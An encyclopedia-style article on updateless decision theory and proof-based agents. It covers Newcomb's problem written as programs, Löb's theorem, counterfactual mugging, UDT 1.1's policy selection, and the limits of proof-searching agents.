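# Updateless decision theory and proof-based agents

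## Newcomb's problem, programs and provability

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice according to which an agent should pick the policy (a mapping from every possible observation to an action) that looked best before the agent observed anything, and then follow it. Wei Dai first described the theory in 2009 on the discussion forum LessWrong, and a few other contributors there soon tried to formalize it mathematically. Their main device was the proof-based agent, a program that chooses by proving statements about what follows from each available action. The subject lies between decision theory and mathematical logic, and much of its literature consists of forum posts.

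### Two boxes and a predictor

The puzzle behind most of this work comes from the physicist William Newcomb. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, describes a being that predicts people's choices and has never, as far as anyone knows, got one wrong. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The being has already made its prediction and has filled the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box. The agent knows all of this.

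| | Being predicted one-boxing | Being predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcomes expected given that the agent takes it. If the being is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing has $11,000, so the theory recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. The choice cannot change the being's earlier prediction, so the probability q that the opaque box is full is the same whatever the agent does. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so the theory recommends two-boxing.

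The main argument for one-boxing is that people who do it end up richer. Causal theorists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, that the problem rewards irrationality. Some concede that a rational person who foresaw the problem would cultivate a disposition to one-box, but hold that one-boxing is still irrational at the time of choice. UDT rejects this split between the best disposition and the best act.

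### The problem as a program

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaced the being and the boxes with two deterministic programs. The agent program A returns 1 for one-boxing or 2 for two-boxing. The world program U contains calls to A and returns the agent's utility, here the number of dollars won. In the notation of his later post, U looks like this:

```
U():
    box1 = 1000
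    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

U calls A twice. The first call is the prediction, which determines what goes into the opaque box, and the second is the choice, which determines which boxes pay out. Since A is deterministic, both calls return the same number. If A returns 1, U returns 1,000,000; if A returns 2, U returns 1,000. The other two outcomes in the payoff table, $1,001,000 and $0, are impossible because they would require the calls to return different numbers.

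That doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. Howard Sobel, a causal decision theorist, argued that even if the prediction is certain to be accurate, the one-boxer would still have done better by taking both boxes. A causal theorist can also fairly object that nothing in U marks the second call as the one under the agent's control. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) takes up this point by rewriting the program so that the agent's action is passed in as a parameter and the prediction is computed separately inside. Anyone who optimises over that parameter alone will hold the prediction fixed and take both boxes for the extra $1,000. Nesov regards this as a bias introduced by the notation. The predictor might run code that looks nothing like A but provably computes the same answer, in which case the prediction depends on A's output just as much as the payout does. He advises replacing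 the parameter with A's output and letting the agent work out for itself where its decision matters.

Once A's output is back in place, U takes no argument, so one cannot compare its values at 1 and 2 as one could for an ordinary function f(x). U's code, which includes the code of A, determines a single constant. If A in fact returns 1, that constant is 1,000,000, and it is hard to say what the question "what if A had returned 2?" means.

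The best-known philosophical treatment of such questions is little help. Robert Stalnaker's analysis, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts "if X had happened, Y would have happened" as true when Y holds in the nearest possible world where X happens, and also when there is no possible world where X happens. A deterministic program's output is a mathematical fact, and on the usual view mathematical facts are the same in every possible world. So if A returns 1, there is no possible world where it returns 2. "If A had returned 2, U would have returned 1,000" is then true, and so is the same sentence with a billion in place of 1,000.

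Nesov's answer is that the agent may not be able to tell what U's output is, even if that output is already settled. A normally doesn't know its own decision until it has made it, and before then it can derive statements of the form "if A returns 2, then U returns 1,000". Proof-based agents use such statements to compare actions.

### Why true statements are not enough

The "if" in such statements is the "implies" of classical logic, which is weaker than the "if" of everyday speech. "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. When P is false, the implication is true regardless of Q, and logicians call it vacuously true.

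Suppose that A two-boxes, so that "A()=1" is false. Then all of these are true:

- A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000
- A()=1 implies U()=0
- A()=2 implies U()=1,000

An agent that had only the second and third statements would conclude that two-boxing is better. It would take both boxes, which would make "A()=1" false and the second statement true, so the agent would have been told nothing false. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post described the same trap with payoffs of 1,000 and 5, in which information from a wholly truthful source leads the agent to choose the 5. Slepnev replied that the distinction between truth and provability seemed to be "the heart of decision theory".

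One can derive the first statement in the list, "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000", from the code of U alone. Deriving the second, "A()=1 implies U()=0", also requires knowing that A does not return 1. It therefore matters more which implications an agent can prove, and from what premises, than which are true.

### Formal systems, soundness and strength

A formal system S consists of axioms, written in a precise language, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof in S is a finite list of statements in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and mathematical induction on the whole numbers. PA can also prove statements about programs, because one can encode a program and the record of its run as numbers. If a program halts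 and returns 1, PA can prove that it does by retracing the run.

S is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA does not lead to a contradiction. But the new system proves that a program searching PA for a contradiction will eventually find one, when in fact the program will run forever.

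In *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, Yudkowsky (2020) says that people believe PA is sound by generalising from experience, since what it proves has always turned out to be true, rather than from a proof in PA. Results about proof-based agents usually assume that S is sound.

Formal systems also differ in strength. ZFC, the usual set-theoretic foundation of mathematics, proves everything about whole numbers that PA proves and more, including that PA is consistent. Much smaller increases in strength are possible. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses a tower of systems in which PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. One of its examples is a program that always defects. PA proves that the program defects, but it does not prove "PA has no proof that this program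 cooperates", because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, and PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency. PA+1 can rule that out, so it proves the statement. Two reasoners may therefore agree on what a simple program does while only one of them can prove that the other will never prove otherwise.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any commonly used formal system leaves some statements undecidable, meaning neither provable nor refutable in the system. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* (Fenner, 2007) derives this result from a few facts about computer programs. Undecidable statements create a practical difficulty for an agent that searches for proofs. A long enough search will find a proof if one exists, but otherwise the search may go on forever, and the agent has no general way to know that it should give up.

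Assuming a halting oracle removes the difficulty. This hypothetical device immediately determines whether a given program ever halts, which no ordinary program can do for all programs. To find out whether S proves P, one writes a program that searches through all the proofs in S and halts if it finds a proof of P, then queries the oracle about that program. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives both A and U access to a halting oracle but lets A use it only to check what S proves.

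The difference between consistency and soundness also matters once programs have an oracle. If S proves something false about the output of an ordinary program that halts, S is inconsistent, because it can also prove the true output by tracing the run. But the output of a program with an oracle can depend on the fact that some search never ends, and S may be unable to prove that fact. S can then prove something false about the program's output and remain consistent. Slepnev first wrote "inconsistent" at one step of his argument and changed it to "unsound" after a reader objected.

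### Löb's theorem

□P means "S proves P". Proofs can be coded as numbers, so □P is a statement about whole numbers and S can reason about it. If S is sound, then "□P implies P" is true for every P, but S cannot prove it for every P.

It does not. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 applies to any formal system S that includes PA:

If S proves "□P implies P", then S proves P.

In other words, S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about sentences equivalent to their own provability. The theorem implies that all such sentences are provable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains.

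The argument uses a self-referential sentence L, which can be constructed by Gödel's methods. S proves that L is equivalent to "□L implies P", or in words, "if S proves this sentence, then P". Now suppose that S also proves "□P implies P".

1. S can reason about what would happen if it had a proof of L. It would then have a proof of "□L implies P", because L is equivalent to that. It would also have a proof of □L, because S can check its own proof of L. Together these give a proof of P. So S proves "□L implies □P".
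2. S also proves "□P implies P", by supposition. Chaining the two, S proves "□L implies P".
3. But "□L implies P" is equivalent to L, so S has now proved L. It can check that proof, which gives it □L.
4. From □L and "□L implies P", S proves P.

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system S of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. LaVictoire (2015), in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, illustrates this with 2+2=5. S can refute 2+2=5, so for S the statement "2+2=5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2+2=5 is provable, then 2+2=5". If S proved that statement, then by Löb's theorem S would also prove 2+2=5.

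For most statements, then, S cannot prove that provability in S implies truth. Statements about programs that act on proofs are an exception, because the code of such a program can make a statement true if it is provable. Barasz and his co-authors give the example of FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it; otherwise it defects. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, the two cooperate, although mutual defection also looks coherent at first. To see why, let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA can prove from the code that FairBot cooperates if P is provable, which is the statement "□P implies P". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P. Slepnev was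 the first to prove that the copies cooperate, in an unpublished draft.

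## Choosing a policy before any observation

The world program for Newcomb's problem calls the agent with no input, but most agents decide after they have observed something. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) addresses how they should use those observations. He gives the agent's program an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data, and asks which output Y it should return.

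### Wei Dai's proposal

Wei Dai starts from the fact that if an agent returns Y on input X, any program that calls the agent with X, or runs equivalent code in its place, also receives Y. He treats the physical universe as a program that runs the agent somewhere inside it. Since the agent doesn't know which program its universe is, it holds a list of candidates P1, P2, P3 and so on.

The agent has preferences about how these programs run. Let E = (E1, E2, ...) be a combination of execution histories, one for each program on the list, and let V(E) be the utility of that combination. In the simplest case, what the agent wants from one world does not depend on what happens in another, and V is a weighted sum:

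V(E) = w1 × v1(E1) + w2 × v2(E2) + ...

Here w1 is the prior probability of P1, v1(E1) is how good the history E1 is, and likewise for the rest.

The agent usually can't compute how every program would run if it returned Y. Wei Dai therefore assumes a "mathematical intuition" module, a subroutine that estimates the likely consequences of each output. He doesn't say how it works, and calls the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem. (Proof-based agents use proofs in its place.) McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the module as a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the programs have the histories E if the agent returns Y on input X. The agent then does two things:

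1. For each possible output Y, it computes the expected utility EU(Y), which is the sum of M(X, Y, E) × V(E) over all E.
2. It returns the output with the highest EU.

The agent uses its input to identify which calls it is answering. It does not use the input to rule out worlds or to raise the weights of those that remain, so w1, w2 and the rest are the same after an observation as before.

An agent that chooses its policy in advance still takes evidence into account in ordinary cases. One of Wei Dai's examples is an urn with five red and five white balls, drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Its input is the list of colours drawn so far. Suppose the first ball is red. The agent's answer to the input "red" affects its score only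 in the orderings that begin with a red ball, because it never receives that input in the others. Four in nine of those orderings have a red ball second, so the agent gets the highest average score by answering 4/9. A Bayesian who updated on the first draw would give the same answer.

The two methods can part ways when the output for one input matters in worlds where the agent never receives that input.

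### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009) had described such a case earlier that year in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, the usual name in these posts for a reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first learns of the game when Omega appears, explains the rules and announces that the coin came up tails.

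| Policy | Tails (probability 1/2) | Heads (probability 1/2) | Prior expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that updates on tails discards the heads column, compares −$100 with $0, and refuses. A UDT agent keeps both columns and pays. In the notation of the earlier world program, with a perfect predictor, the game looks like this:

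```
U():
    tails = -100 if A("tails") == "pay" else 0
    heads = 10000 if A("tails") == "pay" else 0
    return 0.5 * tails + 0.5 * heads
```

U contains both results of the coin toss, each weighted by its prior probability. One can derive from the code that U returns 4,950 if A pays on tails and 0 if A refuses.

The predictor need not be perfect. Wei Dai's version of the game does not specify its accuracy and requires only that paying make a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely. With these amounts, any increase of more than one percentage point is enough, because paying costs $100 in one branch and improves the odds of $10,000 in an equally probable branch.

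Evidential and causal decision theorists both refuse to pay once they know that the coin came up tails, though both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the evidential agent will commit to paying at any time before it learns how the coin landed, because it regards its decision as strong evidence about the prediction. The causal agent will commit only before Omega has scanned it to make the prediction, since a later commitment can't change the scan's result. Both agents would like to bind their later selves to an action that those later selves will not want to take. This is called dynamic inconsistency, and removing it was a large part of the motivation for UDT.

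The analysis assumes that the agent is sure it is not the simulation inside Omega's prediction. An agent that thinks it might be the simulation may pay even under causal or evidential decision theory, since its payment might earn the $10,000.

### Two copies with different inputs

In February 2010, Wei Dai reported a fault in his 2009 version, which picks the best output for the input it receives. He had assumed, in a passage that *UDT1.01* (2024) reproduces, that the best overall strategy "would somehow fall out of" such choices. In his counterexample, two copies of the agent cannot communicate. One receives the input 1 and the other the input 2, and each must return one of two options, here called "left" and "right". Together they win $20 if their outputs differ and nothing if they match.

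The copy with input 1 considers returning "left". The result depends on what the agent returns on input 2, which the choice for input 1 doesn't determine. If the intuition module assigns even odds to the other copy's two options, then "left" and "right" are both worth $10 and the agent needs a tie-breaking rule. The other copy faces the same tie and uses the same rule, so if the rule is to take the alphabetically first option, both return "left" and win nothing.

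The first version would succeed if it were given a module that already assigns probability 1 to the agent returning "left" on input 1 and "right" on input 2, since each copy would then return the output the problem requires. This proves that some agent of the original design succeeds, but the module's builder would have to solve the problem beforehand.

Wei Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole mapping f from inputs to outputs. The module now estimates M(f, E), the probability of the histories E if the agent implements f, and the agent computes EU(f) as the sum of M(f, E) × V(E). It finds the best mapping and only then looks up its own input. In the example there are four mappings to compare:

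| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | $0 |
| left | right | $20 |
| right | left | $20 |
| right | right | $0 |

Two mappings tie at $20, but this isn't a problem because both copies apply the same tie-breaking rule to the same list. They therefore choose the same mapping, which assigns them different actions.

The first version can fail even when no options are tied. In an example from LessWrong, the agent sees a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets the money only if it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent thinks it would have asked for $10 in the other case with probability q. Asking for $10 is then worth 10q and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so the agent asks for $10 whenever q is above 2/3. It reasons the same way in the other case, so its expectation that it would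 ask for $10 is correct. UDT 1.1 compares the mappings directly and asks for $20 whichever way the coin lands.

A proof-based agent can choose a mapping in the same way. For each mapping f, it looks for a proof of "if A implements f, then U()=u". For the two copies, one such statement is "A(1)=left and A(2)=right implies U()=20". Once the agent has proved a utility for each mapping, it selects the mapping with the highest utility and applies it to its actual input.

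The drawback is the number of mappings the agent has to consider. With k possible outputs and m possible inputs, there are k^m mappings. Two outputs and ten inputs give 1,024 mappings, and two outputs and twenty inputs give more than a million. If the input is a string of n bits, there are 2^n possible inputs, so an agent with only two outputs has 2^(2^n) mappings to consider. For eight bits, enough to encode a single typed character, that is 2^256, or about 10^77.

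As McAllister notes, the calculation doesn't depend on the input, so an agent that remembers the result needs to do it only once. The agent could also avoid going through the full list of mappings if it could prove that the best mapping, whichever it is, returns a particular output for the input it received. Proving this may still be very hard, because the agent's behaviour in one situation can affect what others do in a very different one.

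The idea is close to standard game theory, apart from the size of the search. In *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014), Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, draws each problem as a single-player tree of chance moves and decisions. Decision points that the player can't tell apart form an "information set", and a strategy assigns one way of choosing to each set. If one treats the two copies as a single player who moves twice, the best strategy for the tree is the UDT 1.1 answer. Counterfactual mugging also fits, but only if the tree includes a decision point for Omega's simulation of the player. Slepnev says some people are comfortable with this, while others think it raises confusing questions about what counts as an observation.

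### Is paying a mistake?

Nesov stated the main objection to paying in the post that introduced the problem. The coin has already landed, the agent will never see the $10,000, and paying achieves nothing good. He also ruled out two reasons to pay. Omega will never return, so the agent has no reputation to protect, and the coin is deterministic, so the agent can't justify paying by appealing to a large share of parallel worlds in which it landed heads.

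The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a similar complaint about functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT developed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, an agent following the theory can see a million dollars in one of them. The agent still evaluates two-boxing by what that box would probably have contained if the theory recommended two-boxing, and treats what it sees as irrelevant.

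Many defenders of paying argue that, before the toss, anyone would want to be an agent that pays. One commenter on Nesov's post concluded that if you want to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y, you had better do X when Y occurs. Another replied that the toss is over and the two outcomes are no longer equally probable. Neither disputes the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether $4,950 is still the relevant number once the coin is known. The same distinction between a good disposition and a good act divides people over Newcomb's problem. An agent able to rewrite itself before the toss should certainly make itself pay. It doesn't follow that an agent that never did so should behave as if it had, and UDT simply asserts that it should. This assumption has the advantage that a UDT agent doesn't have to foresee and prepare for every such offer.

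According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega often made such offers. That is probably right, but repetition changes the problem, because someone who plays many times and pays will actually collect $10,000 about half the time.

Another defence appeals to what the agent values. Slepnev explains in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) that a UDT agent gives each possible universe a weight that never changes, then chooses the action with the highest weighted total utility across all the universes its decision affects. One can read these weights as how much the agent cares about each universe. Such an agent cares equally about the heads world and the tails world, both before the toss and after learning which one it is in. It therefore gives up $100 in one world to gain $10,000 in another that it values just as much.

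This reading explains the payment, but it gives someone who cares only about the actual world no reason to pay. It turns a disagreement about rationality into one about values. On another possible reading, the agent cares only about the actual world but follows a fixed rule for which acts are right. The prior probabilities in that rule then no longer express any belief about what might happen.

A symmetric version of the game makes refusing harder to defend. Omega now asks for $100 however the coin lands, and afterwards pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that would pay either way ends up with $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, while an agent that gives no weight to the other outcome refuses and gets nothing. A defender of updating can reply that the two requests are so alike that an agent will respond to both in the same way. Its payment is then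 evidence that it would have paid on the other side, which gives it a selfish reason to pay. But if Omega asks for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, the agent can no longer assume that it would respond to both requests alike, even though an agent that would pay either one still gains at least $9,800.

Whether UDT recommends paying depends on the agent's prior. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so refusing is better once p exceeds about 33%. Others replied that in Nesov's problem Omega has actually appeared, while nobody has any reason to expect No-mega. But an updateless agent chooses its policy using its prior, which Omega's appearance doesn't change,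 so the reply works only if No-mega was improbable to begin with.

The recommendation therefore depends on which prior the agent uses and what it knew when it fixed that prior. UDT 1.1 is updateless about coin tosses but not about facts the agent can calculate, as Wei Dai remarked years later in a comment on Slepnev's explanation.

### The Weird Random Newcomb Problem

*Weird Random Newcomb Problem* presents a more recent challenge, in which policy choice recommends two-boxing in a situation that looks like the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Omega draws a program a at random from a huge but finite set of numbered programs, which includes the agent's program b. It runs a with a's own number given twice as input, and fills the opaque box if a one-boxes. The agent b then receives its own number and the number of a, and chooses one box or two. Only b's winnings count.

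If b sees two equal numbers, Omega has by luck drawn b itself and run it on this same input, so it seems that b should one-box, as in the standard problem. Now consider a programmer choosing between two programs for b. The first, p1, one-boxes when the numbers are equal and two-boxes otherwise, while the second, p2, always two-boxes.

| | Omega draws p1 | Omega draws p2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is p1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
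| Agent is p2 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If Omega draws any other program, p1 and p2 earn the same amount. The programmer should therefore choose p2, even though the opaque box is always empty when p2 sees equal numbers.

The post's author argues that three common justifications for UDT, which normally agree, conflict here. If the agent should keep every commitment it would have been wise to make in advance, it should two-box. If it should act as though it controlled every running instance of its own program, it should one-box, because Omega has just run one. It should also one-box if it reasons that it is probably the instance inside Omega's prediction, since Omega's program always receives equal numbers and the player almost never does. The author thinks the advance-commitment reasoning is closest to what UDT means, but finds its advice here far more counterintuitive than in any other problem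 and has therefore become less confident in UDT.

The most useful answer in the comments is that, from the prior standpoint, Omega isn't predicting the agent. Every program in the set has a twin with the opposite behaviour, and Omega is just as likely to draw the twin. If the agent one-boxes on equal numbers, its twin two-boxes on them, so the agent's policy doesn't affect the chance that the opaque box is full. One-boxing only forgoes $1,000 whenever the numbers match. Once the agent conditions on the numbers being equal, the twin is ruled out, Omega becomes a perfect predictor, and one-boxing is better by $999,000. The claim that the agent controls Omega's program assumes that the agent has already conditioned on this. The strength of the argument that the agent is probably inside the prediction depends on whose money the agent cares about, since a program that Omega has drawn nearly always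 fills or empties some other program's box.

Another commenter observed that UDT 1.1 was designed for this kind of question. It first finds the best response to every possible pair of numbers, then applies it to the pair it receives, which leads it to two-box. Others objected to details of the set-up, for instance that many programs in the set could not compare two such enormous numbers within their time limit. The author suggested telling each program whether the numbers match.

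These answers seem correct, and policy choice still meets its own standard, since two-boxing has the higher prior expectation. But the problem shows that "control every instance of yourself" is not an accurate summary of UDT. It also makes the old objection to counterfactual mugging harder to dismiss. In counterfactual mugging, the agent gives up $100 to follow a policy worth $4,950 on average. In this problem, an agent that sees equal numbers gives up $999,000 to follow a policy whose average gain is only $1,000 divided by the number of programs in the set, which is far less than a cent.

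## How a proof-searching agent chooses an action

Wei Dai left open how an agent works out the consequences of its possible outputs. Slepnev's agent, from *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, works them out by searching through proofs. In its simplest form, the agent receives no observation, so its policy is a single action. The agent, A, has its own source code and that of U. A can contain its own source code through quining, a standard technique for writing programs that reconstruct their own text.

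### The algorithm

The agent goes through every proof in S of up to N symbols, where N is a number the programmer chose. It ignores all of them except those that end in a statement of the form "A()=a implies U()=u", and it returns the action with the highest u. In outline:

```
A():
    best_action = 1
    best_utility = -infinity
    for each proof in S of at most N symbols:
        if it proves "A()=a implies U()=u" and u > best_utility:
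            best_action = a
            best_utility = u
    return best_action
```

There are finitely many strings of up to N symbols, and a computer can check whether each one is a valid proof, so the search always ends. A programmer could write this program in any ordinary language, though Slepnev admitted that it would be completely impractical to run. The starting value of best_action matters only if the search finds no statement of the right form. Slepnev's post doesn't cover that case, but when a reader asked about it, he suggested returning a random action or zero.

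### A run on Newcomb's problem

Among the strings that the agent checks for the Newcomb program is a proof that goes like this:

1. Suppose that A()=1.
2. The first line of U sets box1 to 1,000.
3. The second line tests whether A() equals 1. It does, so box2 is 1,000,000.
4. The third line makes the same test with the same result, so U returns box2.
5. Therefore, A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000.

Another proof assumes that A()=2. Both tests then fail, so box2 is 0 and U returns box1 + box2. This proves "A()=2 implies U()=1,000". Neither proof uses any facts about how A works. Each assumes a value for A() and derives the value of U(), which is the usual way to prove an "if" statement.

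Once the agent has checked both proofs, best_action is 1 and best_utility is 1,000,000. The search continues up to the limit, and then A returns 1. Both calls in U therefore return 1, and U returns 1,000,000.

This assumes that the search finds no statement with a utility above 1,000,000, the only kind that could displace the result. Suppose the agent found "A()=2 implies U()=5,000,000" and nothing higher. It would return 2, and U would return 1,000. The statement would then be false, and a system that proves something false about ordinary programs that halt is inconsistent. Proving a statement with too high a utility for one-boxing would also mean that S is inconsistent. So if S is consistent, the agent one-boxes.

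The argument works for other world programs too. When the agent returns an action, the "if" part of the statement it acted on becomes true, so U must return the utility in that statement. The agent therefore always receives the highest utility it found for any action, but it can miss a better action if the search found no proof about it.

### Why the agent needs a utility before it acts

The agent evaluates an action by proving what U returns if A returns that action. It can't feed U different actions and compare the results, because U takes no argument. It also can't run U, because U calls A, which would run U again, and so on without end. A proven implication is therefore the agent's only formal stand-in for "what would happen if I did a". Without one, the agent has no utility for an action and can't compare it with the others. Slepnev's agent skips such actions, and a reader of his later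 work suggested scoring them as zero.

*Controlling Constant Programs* explains why an implication is enough for the agent to act on. The agent usually can't infer whether "A()=1" or "A()=2" is true, but it can make either one true by returning the corresponding number. The implication links that statement to one about U's output, so the agent determines U's output by choosing its own. Nesov calls the pair of implications in Newcomb's problem a "moral argument" for one-boxing. The implication about two-boxing is vacuous because the agent won't two-box, but the one about one-boxing, which the agent acts on, is not.

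The agent also has to make the comparison before it knows its decision. If it first settled on 1 and took "A()=1" as a premise, it could prove "A()=2 implies U()=u" for every u, and the comparison would be worthless. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post ran into this problem when he tried to write the whole set-up as a list of axioms, including the agent's preference for higher utility. His axiom for that preference was roughly this: if A()=a implies U()=u, and A()=b implies U()=v, and u is greater than v, then A() is not b. It looks harmless, but another commenter derived a contradiction from it. In Newcomb's problem the derivation goes as follows:

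1. One-boxing implies 1,000,000 and two-boxing implies 1,000, so by the axiom A() is not 2.
2. Since "A()=2" is false, A()=2 implies U()=1,000,000,000.
3. That is more than the 1,000,000 for one-boxing, so by the axiom A() is not 1.
4. But A returns either 1 or 2.

Slepnev's agent avoids the contradiction because the rule "take the highest utility" is part of A's code, not an axiom of S. The code uses only the implications that the search proves, which are far fewer than the true ones. S can still prove facts about this code, but to prove that A returns 1, S would have to prove that the search will find no higher utility for 2, which comes close to proving S's own consistency.

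### What the length limit does

The agent A always halts, so S can prove "A()=1" by retracing A's run. If A found this proof and could still extend it by a few lines, it could prove "A()=2 implies U()=1,000,000,000". It would then return 2, contradicting the proof it had just found.

The length limit prevents the agent from finding a proof that traces its own search step by step. Such a trace has to cover the checking of every candidate proof of up to N symbols, and there are vastly more than N candidates. Even with an alphabet of two symbols and a limit of 100, there are about 2.5 × 10^30 candidates, so the trace would be at least that many symbols long. Someone outside the program could use a longer proof to establish what the agent will do.

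A shorter proof of A's output would not change this. If the agent could prove "A() is not 2" with a few lines to spare, it could also prove an enormous utility for two-boxing. It would then two-box, and S would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore has no such proof, except perhaps one so close to the length limit that the extra lines don't fit. For the same reason, the agent normally finds only one utility per action, since two different utilities for two-boxing would together prove that it does not two-box. Slepnev found it striking that the agent knows its own code perfectly, yet never notices that all but one of the options it is considering are logically impossible.

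The limit N works, but its value is hard to choose. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls it a "magic constant" because one can't derive it from the world program. Suppose U must complete a long computation before paying a one-boxer. The natural proof about one-boxing then has to cover that computation and may be longer than N. If it is, the agent finds only the statement about two-boxing and takes the $1,000. A programmer can raise N, but U could always contain a longer computation.

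*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a subtler problem that this kind of padding can cause. In its example, the padding lengthens the natural proof about the better action, while a valid but misleading proof about the worse action stays about the same length.

The agent's choice depends on how U is written as well as on what it computes, and two agents that differ only in the limit N can act differently in the same world. This makes the procedure a poor basis for defining the best action, which was Slepnev's goal, though it may be tolerable in a practical program. Simply removing the limit would not work, because the search would then need another rule for when to stop. The agent might stop at a misleading proof before it reached the genuine one, and acting on the misleading proof would make its conclusion true.

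### A predictor with different code

One reader of Slepnev's 2010 post thought the proof search was unnecessary, because the agent could replace the calls to A in U with a constant, run the result for each possible action and pick the best. This works in the original Newcomb program, and Slepnev agreed that his agent adds little when the calls are easy to find.

The two methods come apart in a variant from *Controlling Constant Programs*, where a separate program makes the prediction. With B as the predictor, the variant looks like this:

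```
U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if B() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

B returns the same number as A but runs different code. The substitution method finds only the call to A on the last line and misses the copy of the agent's decision in B. An agent using this method therefore holds the prediction fixed, which is the mistake Nesov warned against, and two-boxes for the extra $1,000. B also returns 2, so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets only $1,000.

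A proof-searching agent has to discover where in the world its decision makes a difference, because it doesn't start from a list of the places where it appears. Nesov therefore calls its influence "ambient control". If the agent can prove "A()=B()", it can suppose that A()=1, derive B()=1 and conclude that U()=1,000,000. Supposing A()=2 leads to 1,000 in the same way, so the agent one-boxes. U doesn't need to mention A at all. If a call to a third program replaced the remaining call to A, the agent would still one-box as long as it could prove that this program also returned the same number as A.

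The outcome now depends on whether the agent can find a proof that A()=B(). If B is just A with the variables renamed, a proof in S can match the two programs step by step without tracing either run. But if B works in a completely different way, the shortest proof may be far longer than N. In that case, the agent can prove from "A()=1" only that U returns either 0 or 1,000,000, and from "A()=2" only that U returns either 1,000 or 1,001,000. Neither result assigns a single utility to an action, so the search finds nothing usable and the agent falls back on its default, whereas the substitution method reasons its way to two-boxing. Slepnev acknowledged that requiring the equivalence to be derivable from the code was "a very strong condition".

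### Intervening on a graph

Another approach keeps the dependence explicit and tries to represent it correctly. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) compares this approach with proof search. A counterpossible is a "what if" question with a logically impossible premise, such as "what if A returned 2?" when A in fact returns 1.

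The graph approach adapts the computer scientist Judea Pearl's treatment of causation. Each relevant event is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, one cuts the arrows into the action's node, sets the node to that action and follows the remaining arrows forward. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a causal graph, neither player's action affects the other's. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Both programs therefore defect and get 1 each.

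To get the UDT answer, one adds a node for the algorithm that both players run, with arrows to both actions, and intervenes on that node instead. Setting it to "cooperate" gives 2, and "defect" gives 1.

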